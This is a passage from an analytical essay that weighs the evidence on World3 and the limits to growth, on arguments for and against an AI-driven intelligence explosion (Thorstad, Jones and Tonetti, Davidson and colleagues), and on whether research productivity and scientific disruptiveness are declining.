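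Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974. According to Branderhorst's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), they accused Nordhaus of studying equations in isolation, although the model's behaviour comes from the feedback between them. They also pointed out that they had used historical data to choose the model's numbers, though without fitting the equations statistically.

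The reply refutes the claim that the model used no data, but choosing a plausible number does not test a relationship. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that there was hardly any worldwide evidence on how pollution shortens lives, so the World3 team drew several possible curves. They checked that the choice did not change the general pattern, and settled on a curve in which ten times the 1970 level of pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times does a great deal. With this curve, pollution ends growth in several of their runs.

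Other economists, including Robert Solow, objected that the model had no price mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more or switch to something else. *Update to limits to growth*, a 2021 article that grew out of the Harvard thesis and appeared under the new surname Herrington, answered that prices leave out much of the damage from pollution. Fossil fuels alone receive subsidies worth about 6.4 percent of world output, if environmental damage that nobody pays for is counted as a subsidy. Both sides have a point, because prices give early warning about things that people buy and sell, such as copper, but not about the state of the atmosphere.

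In 1980 a version of this dispute became a bet. The economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity makes raw materials cheaper in the long run, offered to bet that prices would fall. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich, author of the 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues and chose $1,000 worth of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but the price of the metals fell by more than half after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

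Simon's win is fair evidence against the idea that a growing population quickly makes metals scarce, but it is a weak test of overshoot. Branderhorst notes that Ehrlich would have won over some other ten-year periods, that nobody from the World3 team took part, and that the model has no prices for particular metals. Some of its runs assume that resources never run short, and growth still ends. Ten years is also shorter than the delays that Meadows and colleagues worried about. Simon's argument is strongest for metals, because they have owners and prices, and the bet did not cover soil, fish stocks or carbon dioxide.

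### World3 against the data

In 2008, 2012 and 2014, the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared World3's output with what had actually happened. Each time, the world was following the standard run more closely than a scenario with much better technology or one with both better technology and an end to growth.

Herrington repeated the comparison with the 2004 version of the model and data up to about 2019. The study covered ten variables, including population, food per person, pollution and human welfare. For each variable, Herrington looked for the scenarios that fitted best, and counted all of them when they tied:

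| Scenario | Assumptions | How it ends | Times it fitted best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | No change from past trends | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, with priorities other than growth | Stable, with high welfare | 3 |

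All four scenarios came within 20 percent of the real figures for most variables. The main exception was pollution, which Herrington measured by carbon dioxide and by discarded plastic. The scenarios' pollution was 64 to 68 percent above the plastic figures.

The scenarios match the data less well on trends than on levels. All four put food per person 10 to 15 percent below the actual figure, and over the last five years of data they show it falling when it actually rose. In the business-as-usual scenario, industrial output per person has almost stopped growing, but in reality it kept rising. Herrington explains that small changes in a variable can produce misleadingly large percentage errors. This accounts for the size of the errors, but not for why food per person moved in the wrong direction in the model.

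The good match on levels is also less impressive than it sounds, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2020. Data up to 2019 mostly confirm that the world kept growing, which happens in all four. Herrington says that a few more years of data could change the ranking, and that the two best-fitting scenarios, only one of which ends in collapse, could not be told apart. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) adds that some of the most important quantities, such as non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are hard to check against the available data.

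Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit the past 50 years of data. They tried many values for each, kept the one that brought the output closest to the data, and repeated the process until the fit hardly improved. The recalibrated model again resembles the business-as-usual scenario, with higher peaks. In it, resources run short and the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030.

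The overall error fell by 18 percent, mainly because industrial output, pollution and services fitted better. The fit worsened slightly for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force was 102 percent, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110, which largely explains why pollution no longer causes the collapse. Adjusting so many values can improve the fit without making the model a better description of the world.

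Nebel and colleagues took the recent falls in human welfare and education indices, which came during the COVID-19 pandemic, as signs of a turning point. A January 2026 guest post on The Seneca Effect, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, argues that the pandemic may have distorted the recalibration, and adjusts the model to car sales instead. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say the model's relationships may not hold once a collapse begins. By December 2026, almost three years into their window, world population was still growing and no general collapse had begun.

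Some supporters have nonetheless begun to treat the model almost as a forecast. Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who has long defended *The Limits to Growth*, used to insist that such models only illustrate what could happen. His *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025) suggests that this changes as the future gets closer. But the usual defence of World3 depends on not taking its dates literally. Critics have shown since the 1970s that small changes to its numbers can alter a run considerably, as *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) also notes. Turner repeated some of the critics' changes and found that the timing moved but overshoot and collapse remained. If the timing is that uncertain, a better fit to recent data is weak evidence about whether a collapse is due this decade.

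*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports the supporters' other answer, that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. The runs are not independent evidence, because they all share a structure in which population and industry grow exponentially towards fixed limits. Their agreement mainly reflects that structure. The structure may be right, but the data so far come almost entirely from the period of growth and are not enough to tell.

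### Growth as the common cause

A few writers think the knowledge and environmental versions of the singularity describe two results of the pursuit of economic growth. Salvador Pueyo makes the most detailed argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He is an ecologist sympathetic to degrowth, a movement that wants rich societies to use fewer resources and share more. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, arriving in an economy where governments leave almost all decisions to markets. He also supposes that engineers already know how to make AI pursue the goals they give it.

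In Pueyo's economy, companies that grow fastest displace the others, much as in natural selection. Growth depends on the earnings a company keeps:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − depreciation − net taxes.

Competition therefore pushes every term after the first towards its minimum. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners shrink too, because companies that pay them fall behind those that don't. Eventually companies sell mainly to other companies, and the economy grows without serving anyone. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because the rich would also lose and might join everyone else in changing the system.

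Pueyo expects nature to fare no better. Advanced AI could make production extremely efficient, but companies would use the savings to grow further, which economists call the rebound effect. Even with cheap, clean fusion power, growth would reach a limit, because all the energy that people use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would reach 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight in about 140 years, enough to warm the climate considerably. At 10 percent it would take about 43 years, so accelerating knowledge would bring overshoot sooner by speeding up growth.

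Pueyo calls this a thought experiment and states its main assumptions, that politics places almost no limits on markets and that technology is as advanced as it can be. The step about owners is weaker than he acknowledges, because a company without owners has to get its first capital from someone who wants nothing back, and real companies have paid dividends for centuries without dying out. The argument shows that AI which faithfully pursues its company's goals could still be bad for nearly everyone, but not that the economy has to shrink, since taxes, ownership rules or limits on resource use would also remove the conditions he assumes.

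O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this to current AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI act on human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing, so AI built within it probably will be too. More fundamentally, they propose aiming for enough instead of the maximum. They also recommend capping resource use to stop efficiency gains from turning into more consumption, treating AI as a shared resource, and favouring tools that help people over systems that act on their own.

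Their environmental argument assumes that output stays closely tied to energy and materials, and that AI makes output grow very fast. If AI halved the energy needed per unit of output but output grew tenfold, energy use would rise fivefold. But the forecasts they collect range from a few extra percent of output over a decade to explosive growth, and under the lowest forecasts this problem would be small. They also write that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. This is more of an analogy than a mechanism, because developers train AI on texts and tasks, not on national income. The commercial pressure on developers is easier to document, and it would be enough to support the argument that companies may neglect safety.

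In *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), written for an organisation that campaigns for an economy without growth, Dave Rollo likewise blames the growth imperative for both damage to the biosphere and recklessness in AI. But countries also race each other for security. States built nuclear weapons without expecting them to raise national income, and the West Point officers who told Chalmers that the United States would not stop AI research cited a foreign rival as the reason. Abandoning growth as an economic goal would weaken the commercial motive for the AI race but leave the military one in place.

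## The case for gradual and limited change

A person can expect AI to change the world enormously and still reject the singularity thesis. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that machine intelligence will then keep accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. He does not call this physically impossible, but he thinks it is so unlikely at the outset that its defenders need strong evidence, and that they have not produced it.

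### Thorstad's reasons and the replies to them

Thorstad first argues that sustained hyperbolic growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so proponents must do more than show that nothing rules it out. How extraordinary it would be depends on the comparison, since few technologies have grown that way for long, but world population did for about three centuries before that pattern ended. The burden of proof is also far lighter for smaller claims, such as Chan and colleagues' projection that AI research will run at ten times today's pace, than for the claim that a machine will become a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind as contentious but worth serious consideration.

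Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first and nothing replaces them. AI researchers would cope better than people with the growing amount that a researcher has to know, but Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain, not in the researcher. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

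Supporters of an intelligence explosion mostly accept that progress gets harder, but answer that the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Forethought found that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of people working on it has grown, which would put r, the returns to research effort, above 1. Thorstad's compounding argument includes the rising difficulty but omits the growing workforce. His stronger point is that r would have to stay above 1 for many doublings, and nobody has measured whether it would.

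His next reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Hardly anyone on the other side denies these limits. Ord notes that the standard equations treat diminishing returns the same way at every scale, so diminishing returns alone never stop growth in them, and he adds the limits himself. The two sides therefore disagree about how high the limits are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on that much power, and data centres have vastly more. That makes a limit near the human level unlikely, but it does not show that a thousandfold improvement is possible.

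Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power may not bring exponential growth in intelligence. Researchers who studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion has to explain what it means for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent.

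Whether progress is linear depends on the units, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon now looks like one, although the computing power behind it also grew exponentially.

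The argument also matters less if companies can copy AI researchers, because twice the computing power runs twice as many copies, even if no copy is more intelligent. Thorstad's finding would then be evidence only against improvements in the quality of each researcher.

### What he says about Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad uses these reasons against the two best-known philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion. Chalmers had argued from the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, because many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Chalmers can fall back on his weaker thesis, which needs only one ability that improves itself, but the Turing example doesn't support that thesis either, since Turing's computers could not design anything.

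In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the design effort that goes into a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. The result is the speed at which intelligence, I, grows. If a system supplies effort in proportion to I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then

dI/dt = I ÷ (1/I) = I²,

which is hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since semiconductor research needed eighteen times as much of it in 2014 as in 1971 to sustain Moore's law. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

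The correction is right, but the conclusion does not follow for hardware. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-millionfold in that time. Eighteen times the effort produced yearly gains about three million times larger in absolute terms, so the effort per unit of improvement fell by a factor of more than 160,000. With that figure, Bostrom's equation gives growth proportional to about I^1.8, which still reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other premise, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware improves.

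### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Thorstad's remaining reason is the most influential, and it comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days go on work that nothing can speed up. If AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9, so it is about nine times faster overall. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days. In general,

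overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s),

where b is the share of the original time that stays as it was and s is the speed-up of the rest. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time that stays as it was | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
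| None | 10 | 100 | none |

If AI cannot yet speed up a tenth of the work, making it a thousand times faster on the rest, instead of a hundred, raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9 times. Keeping AI at a hundred times faster but automating half of that tenth raises the overall speed-up to almost 17 times. Beyond a certain point, the overall pace depends almost entirely on how quickly AI takes over the slow tasks.

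A single bottleneck, which Thorstad infers is enough to stop an intelligence explosion, would stop a thousandfold acceleration but not necessarily the tenfold one that Chan and colleagues project. The share b can also change. When some steps come to take almost no effort, people can reorganise the work around them, for example by running a thousand simulations to choose one laboratory experiment.

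*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls bottleneck objections relatively weak for a similar reason. Even if regulation or a preference for human work kept large parts of the economy unautomated, automating the rest would produce massive one-off gains. Still, the review considers explosive economic growth this century only about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work. It warns against high confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

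### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones later extended the argument to the whole economy with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The paper describes production as a set of tasks that all have to happen. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task gives unlimited output overall. If it is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total, as the weakest link limits a chain.

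Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share v of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is one half, this is 1/(1 − v), the same ceiling as in the project above. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which lowers the ceiling. At that value, infinitely good software would add less than 1 percent to output, because software makes up only about 2 percent of the American economy. Infinite productivity at all the work people can do on a computer, about a third of the economy, would add less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, the same change would multiply output by 3.4. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, though many would move to the tasks still in short supply.

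The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, and Jones and Tonetti have a good piece of evidence that it is below 1. Chips now hold some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could readily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

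Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In one scenario, machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even that explosion takes about 40 years, because it can't happen until machines take over the last human tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, the explosion never happens, and growth eventually drops to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year.

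Their model has its own threshold, Φ, which plays much the same part as r. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and they approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3,

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The historical figure for x is 1.7, which puts Φ just below 1, and at 1.8 it would be just above. To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call heroic. Nobody can say from such data which side of the threshold the economy is on. For the next few decades it hardly matters, because growth this close to the threshold changes slowly on either side. In the first scenario, the futures with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years.

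How far AI raises x matters much more, and critics dispute the paper on this point. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. By then, the paper's fastest scenario for 2040 had risen from just under 10 percent to 13 percent, so the estimates are far from settled.

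AI's dangers may arrive quickly even if its economic gains come slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if production needs every link in a chain, breaking one link can do great damage. A bad actor might use an AI that excels at programming to attack the financial system long before the same AI made anyone much richer.

### The reply from Davidson and his co-authors

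A bottleneck can be built into the test for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the condition that r exceeds 1 with

r × e × k > 1.

The variable e is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and k is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. With r at 1.5 and k at 1, the loop accelerates if research effort rises as fast as AI capability, so that e is 1. If bottlenecks halve the rise in research effort, e is 0.5, the product of r, e and k is 0.75, and progress slows down.

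Tom Davidson of Forethought and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek add loops that run outside AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, count two kinds. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, as better chips do for AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if

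T + E > D,

where T and E are the strengths of the two loops and D is the drag from diminishing returns. In a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put the same condition in terms of money: a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Call the return m. If m is 0.9 and people reinvest everything, each round is smaller than the last and the total never exceeds ten dollars. If m is above 1, every round is larger than the one before.

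By one study's calculation from past research data, AI would have to do only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector to cross the threshold, and 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much milder for chips. In the study's simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

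Those results leave out bottlenecks. The 13 percent figure assumes that σ equals 1, the value at which plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, and the six-year simulation also omits them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI. They add that crossing the threshold may change little for a long time, since output could take many decades to become infinite if the loops are only just strong enough. If m is 1.01, for example, the sums take 70 rounds to double.

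They reply to Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own faster scenario has the same result, so the two teams disagree more about the speed of automation than about the mathematics. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI learns each task from data about that task, and the last human tasks disappear very slowly. Growth still becomes infinite at a finite date once people can build up capital, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. However, the result does not specify that date, wages stagnate along the way, and the model assumes that data never becomes outdated.

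### Change at the speed of institutions

Economists locate the bottleneck in tasks, while Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, locate it in organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so "normal" there does not mean minor.

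They reject the view that superintelligence will sweep every obstacle aside, which they call technological determinism and attribute to many heads of AI companies, but they don't treat institutions as fixed. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) describes their example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. If a drug took twelve years to reach patients, eight of them in trials, instant discovery would cut the wait to eight years. Reforming the trials to take half as long would save another four years, as much as perfect AI would save in discovery.

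This is a strong argument about medicine, law or government, and von Neumann made an early version of it in 1955. It applies less well to research inside AI companies, which can try new training methods without a regulator's approval and adopt their own tools immediately. An explosion could happen there while hospitals changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this possibility, listing AI's prospects of improving itself among the questions that need evidence. More broadly, they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would be useful whether change is fast or slow.

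### The argument from history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), scholars of government at Georgetown University, question whether anyone can know the course of AI in advance. They divide the people who expect AI to transform society into those who hold a strong view, that the transformation is inevitable, and those who hold a weak view, that it is likely. Vinge held the strong view in 1983, when he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would come, and thought that how it came did not matter. Kurzweil calls the singularity our destiny. Bostrom's weaker view depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being possible.

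Fisher and Severini trace such confidence back to Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and later extended it to human thought. They argue that the strong version, which holds that superintelligence is inevitable, rests on beliefs about how history works, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle. It carries a heavy burden of proof, since one plausible way for the trend to stop is enough to defeat it. Believing it can also help make it come true, because people who think that someone will certainly build superintelligence have a reason to race to be first.

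The argument works well against the claim that a singularity is inevitable, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is. Sceptics also extrapolate from history when they expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. The objections from Thorstad and from Jones and Tonetti have the advantage of resting on measurable quantities.

### Evidence that would count against gradual change

Thorstad wants evidence that growth would persist across many rounds of self-improvement, not only at the start. He also wants a measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and a reason to think that more intelligence brings proportionately more skill at designing AI. A series of AI generations that each shortened the work on the next, without a matching rise in spending on chips, would largely meet that demand.

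Capital's share of income is one sign to watch. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it climbs towards 100 percent if machines take over every task but stays near 37 percent in their middle case. A lasting rise in computing's share of income while computing kept getting cheaper would weaken their case for a low σ. Davidson and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of income, the returns to research effort, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

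Evidence that new AI capabilities were changing medicine, law and government within months, without reform, would count against the view of Kapoor and colleagues. National productivity statistics would eventually reflect such changes, but an explosion confined to AI research would show first inside the laboratories. Tests of AI agents on unpublished research questions therefore matter so much to both sides.

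## Whether knowledge is getting harder to produce

The knowledge version of the singularity thesis depends on each advance making the next one easier. Thorstad's main objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Testing these claims requires a measure of knowledge, and the oldest is a count of scientific papers.

### Price's doomsday

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, pioneered such counts in the early 1960s. He found that science had grown exponentially through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. According to *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025), he thought the number of papers might be doubling in as little as ten years.

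Price did not expect this growth to last, and *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American labour force. Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". Since that takes fewer than seven doublings, Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Like von Foerster three years earlier, he used an absurd outcome to show that growth had to slow. He expected science to run short of money and talented people in the twenty-first century.

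The number of papers has not levelled off yet. Tijssen and colleagues found that it grew by 5.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2021 in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, doubling every 13 years. Earlier estimates range from about 5 percent a year since the 1950s to 8 or 9 percent since the 1980s, so the growth rate is uncertain even for a simple count of papers.

The resources going into science also grew. Tijssen and colleagues used figures from 47 countries that together produce more than 90 percent of the world's papers. University research spending and the number of papers both tripled there, so a paper costs about as much as it did twenty years ago. The number of university researchers only doubled. The average researcher's output rose from 2.0 papers a year to 3.3, but the rise levelled off after 2015.

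In some fields the workforce is growing faster than before. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) estimates that the number of people publishing in astronomy grew 4.0 percent a year in the last quarter of the twentieth century and has grown 4.7 percent a year since. Much of the increase probably comes from China and India, where the number has recently grown by about 15 percent a year. This growth postpones Price's ceiling but does not remove it, because there is a limit to the share of each country's people who can do research.

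### What a count of papers leaves out

Price knew that his data had a weakness, and remarked that it is much more convenient to make an easy measurement than to work out what one has measured. He also guessed that the number of papers of remarkably high quality doubles only every twenty years. If so, over a century in which the total number of papers grows a thousandfold, the number of excellent ones grows only 32-fold.

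Papers can also become easier to write, as they recently have on arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before journal review). According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. If each doubling took a quarter as long as the one before, submissions would follow a hyperbolic curve and become infinite in May 2027. But the number of papers does not measure the amount of knowledge.

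AI is a likelier explanation. Boboris writes that before AI, one person could produce only so many papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond that. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send only two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while the staff improve their procedures. According to The Insider, moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow subjects, single studies split into several papers, and dense machine-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many of the poor papers. The cap has not reduced the total so far. The server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

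Some of the extra papers may contain real discoveries. Avasthi (2026) argues that a scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have. Both explanations could be true, and counting papers cannot distinguish between them.

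### Research productivity

Economists get round this problem by measuring what research achieves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the equation

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in something measurable, such as the density of transistors on a chip. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it also reflects money spent on equipment. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

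Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year for more than four decades. Keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom. Percentage growth per researcher has therefore fallen by about 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of their paper that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 percent a year.

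They also found declining research productivity in farming and medicine. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford summary of the work, adds that research productivity fell rapidly at more than 85 percent of publicly traded companies while their research spending rose. Productivity fell by an average of about 10 percent a year.

Kurzweil could accept most of this, because he expects every technology to follow an S-curve and become harder to improve until another replaces it. A study that follows chips or maize for forty years will find diminishing returns and may miss the replacement. The figure for the whole economy is better evidence against him, since it includes new technologies as they arrive. But it is less precise, because economic growth depends on more than research and the statistics miss many improvements that nobody pays for.

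The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each chip researcher achieves far more in absolute terms than in 1971, and ideas are "harder to find" only in the sense that each researcher now produces a smaller percentage improvement. Percentages are the sensible measure for economists who want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes.

### Steady progress from more and more researchers

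If each researcher produces less growth every year, the growth of chips and incomes needs an explanation. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had grown fast enough to offset the falling productivity. The equation used for AI software shows how this works if S stands for knowledge in general. When research effort grows at a constant rate, knowledge settles into steady exponential growth, with

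growth rate of knowledge = r × growth rate of research effort,

where r is the returns to research effort.

For chips, density grew by 35 percent a year while effort grew by about 7 percent, so r was between 4 and 5. That estimate is probably too high, because chip designers also used advances from other fields. Relihan, writing for MIT's business school, reports that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.5 percent a year, to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, r for the whole economy is a little under 0.4. Research productivity fell in both cases, so falling productivity alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether r is above 1.

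If research effort stopped growing, knowledge would keep growing, but more and more slowly. Suppose twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. With the figures for the whole economy, growth would fall to 1 percent after about 19 years and to 0.5 percent after about 56. It would never reach zero, because problems get harder only as researchers solve them, and researchers would be solving them more slowly.

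MIT IDE's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), a summary of the research, warns that growth in advanced countries will slow unless they keep raising research effort. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that readers outside economics have misunderstood the paper, because stagnation follows only if the supply of researchers also stops keeping pace as ideas get harder to find. The supply of human researchers will eventually fall behind, since their share of the workforce cannot rise forever and the UN expects world population to peak in the 2080s. Machines that do research could keep the supply growing, so the optimists' case now depends heavily on them.

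### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a score called the CD index, which compares how later papers cite a paper and the earlier work it refers to:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

A paper's score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the new work has made the older work unnecessary. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

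In the physical sciences, the average disruption score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and it also fell steeply in other fields. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, but the total number of papers grew enormously. If the index is right, breakthroughs have come at a steady rate, with each one taking more and more papers.

The formula gives a misleading score when a database lists no references for a paper, because B and R are then zero and the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 that a bug in plotting software had hidden from the graphs in the 2023 study. In a similar open database, 97 percent of the papers with that score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked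 up a hundred of these and found that 93 did have references. Missing references are more common for older papers, so part of the fall in the average score reflects better record-keeping. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

*Nature* published the criticism in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, quotes one of them saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears once they correct the errors. The *Nature* article's title makes the weaker claim that the errors "can partially drive" the decline.

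The original team replied in *Nature* on the same day, according to INSEAD, where Park now works. In a preprint of their case, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reran the analysis on the critics' database without the papers that lacked references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Of the hundred papers that the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study, which had the references for 45 of them.

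This is a good defence of the original data, but the reply also shows that the decline is much smaller than it first looked. When Park and colleagues adjusted for papers without references and for changes in citation habits, the score fell by 0.082 over the whole period. That is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

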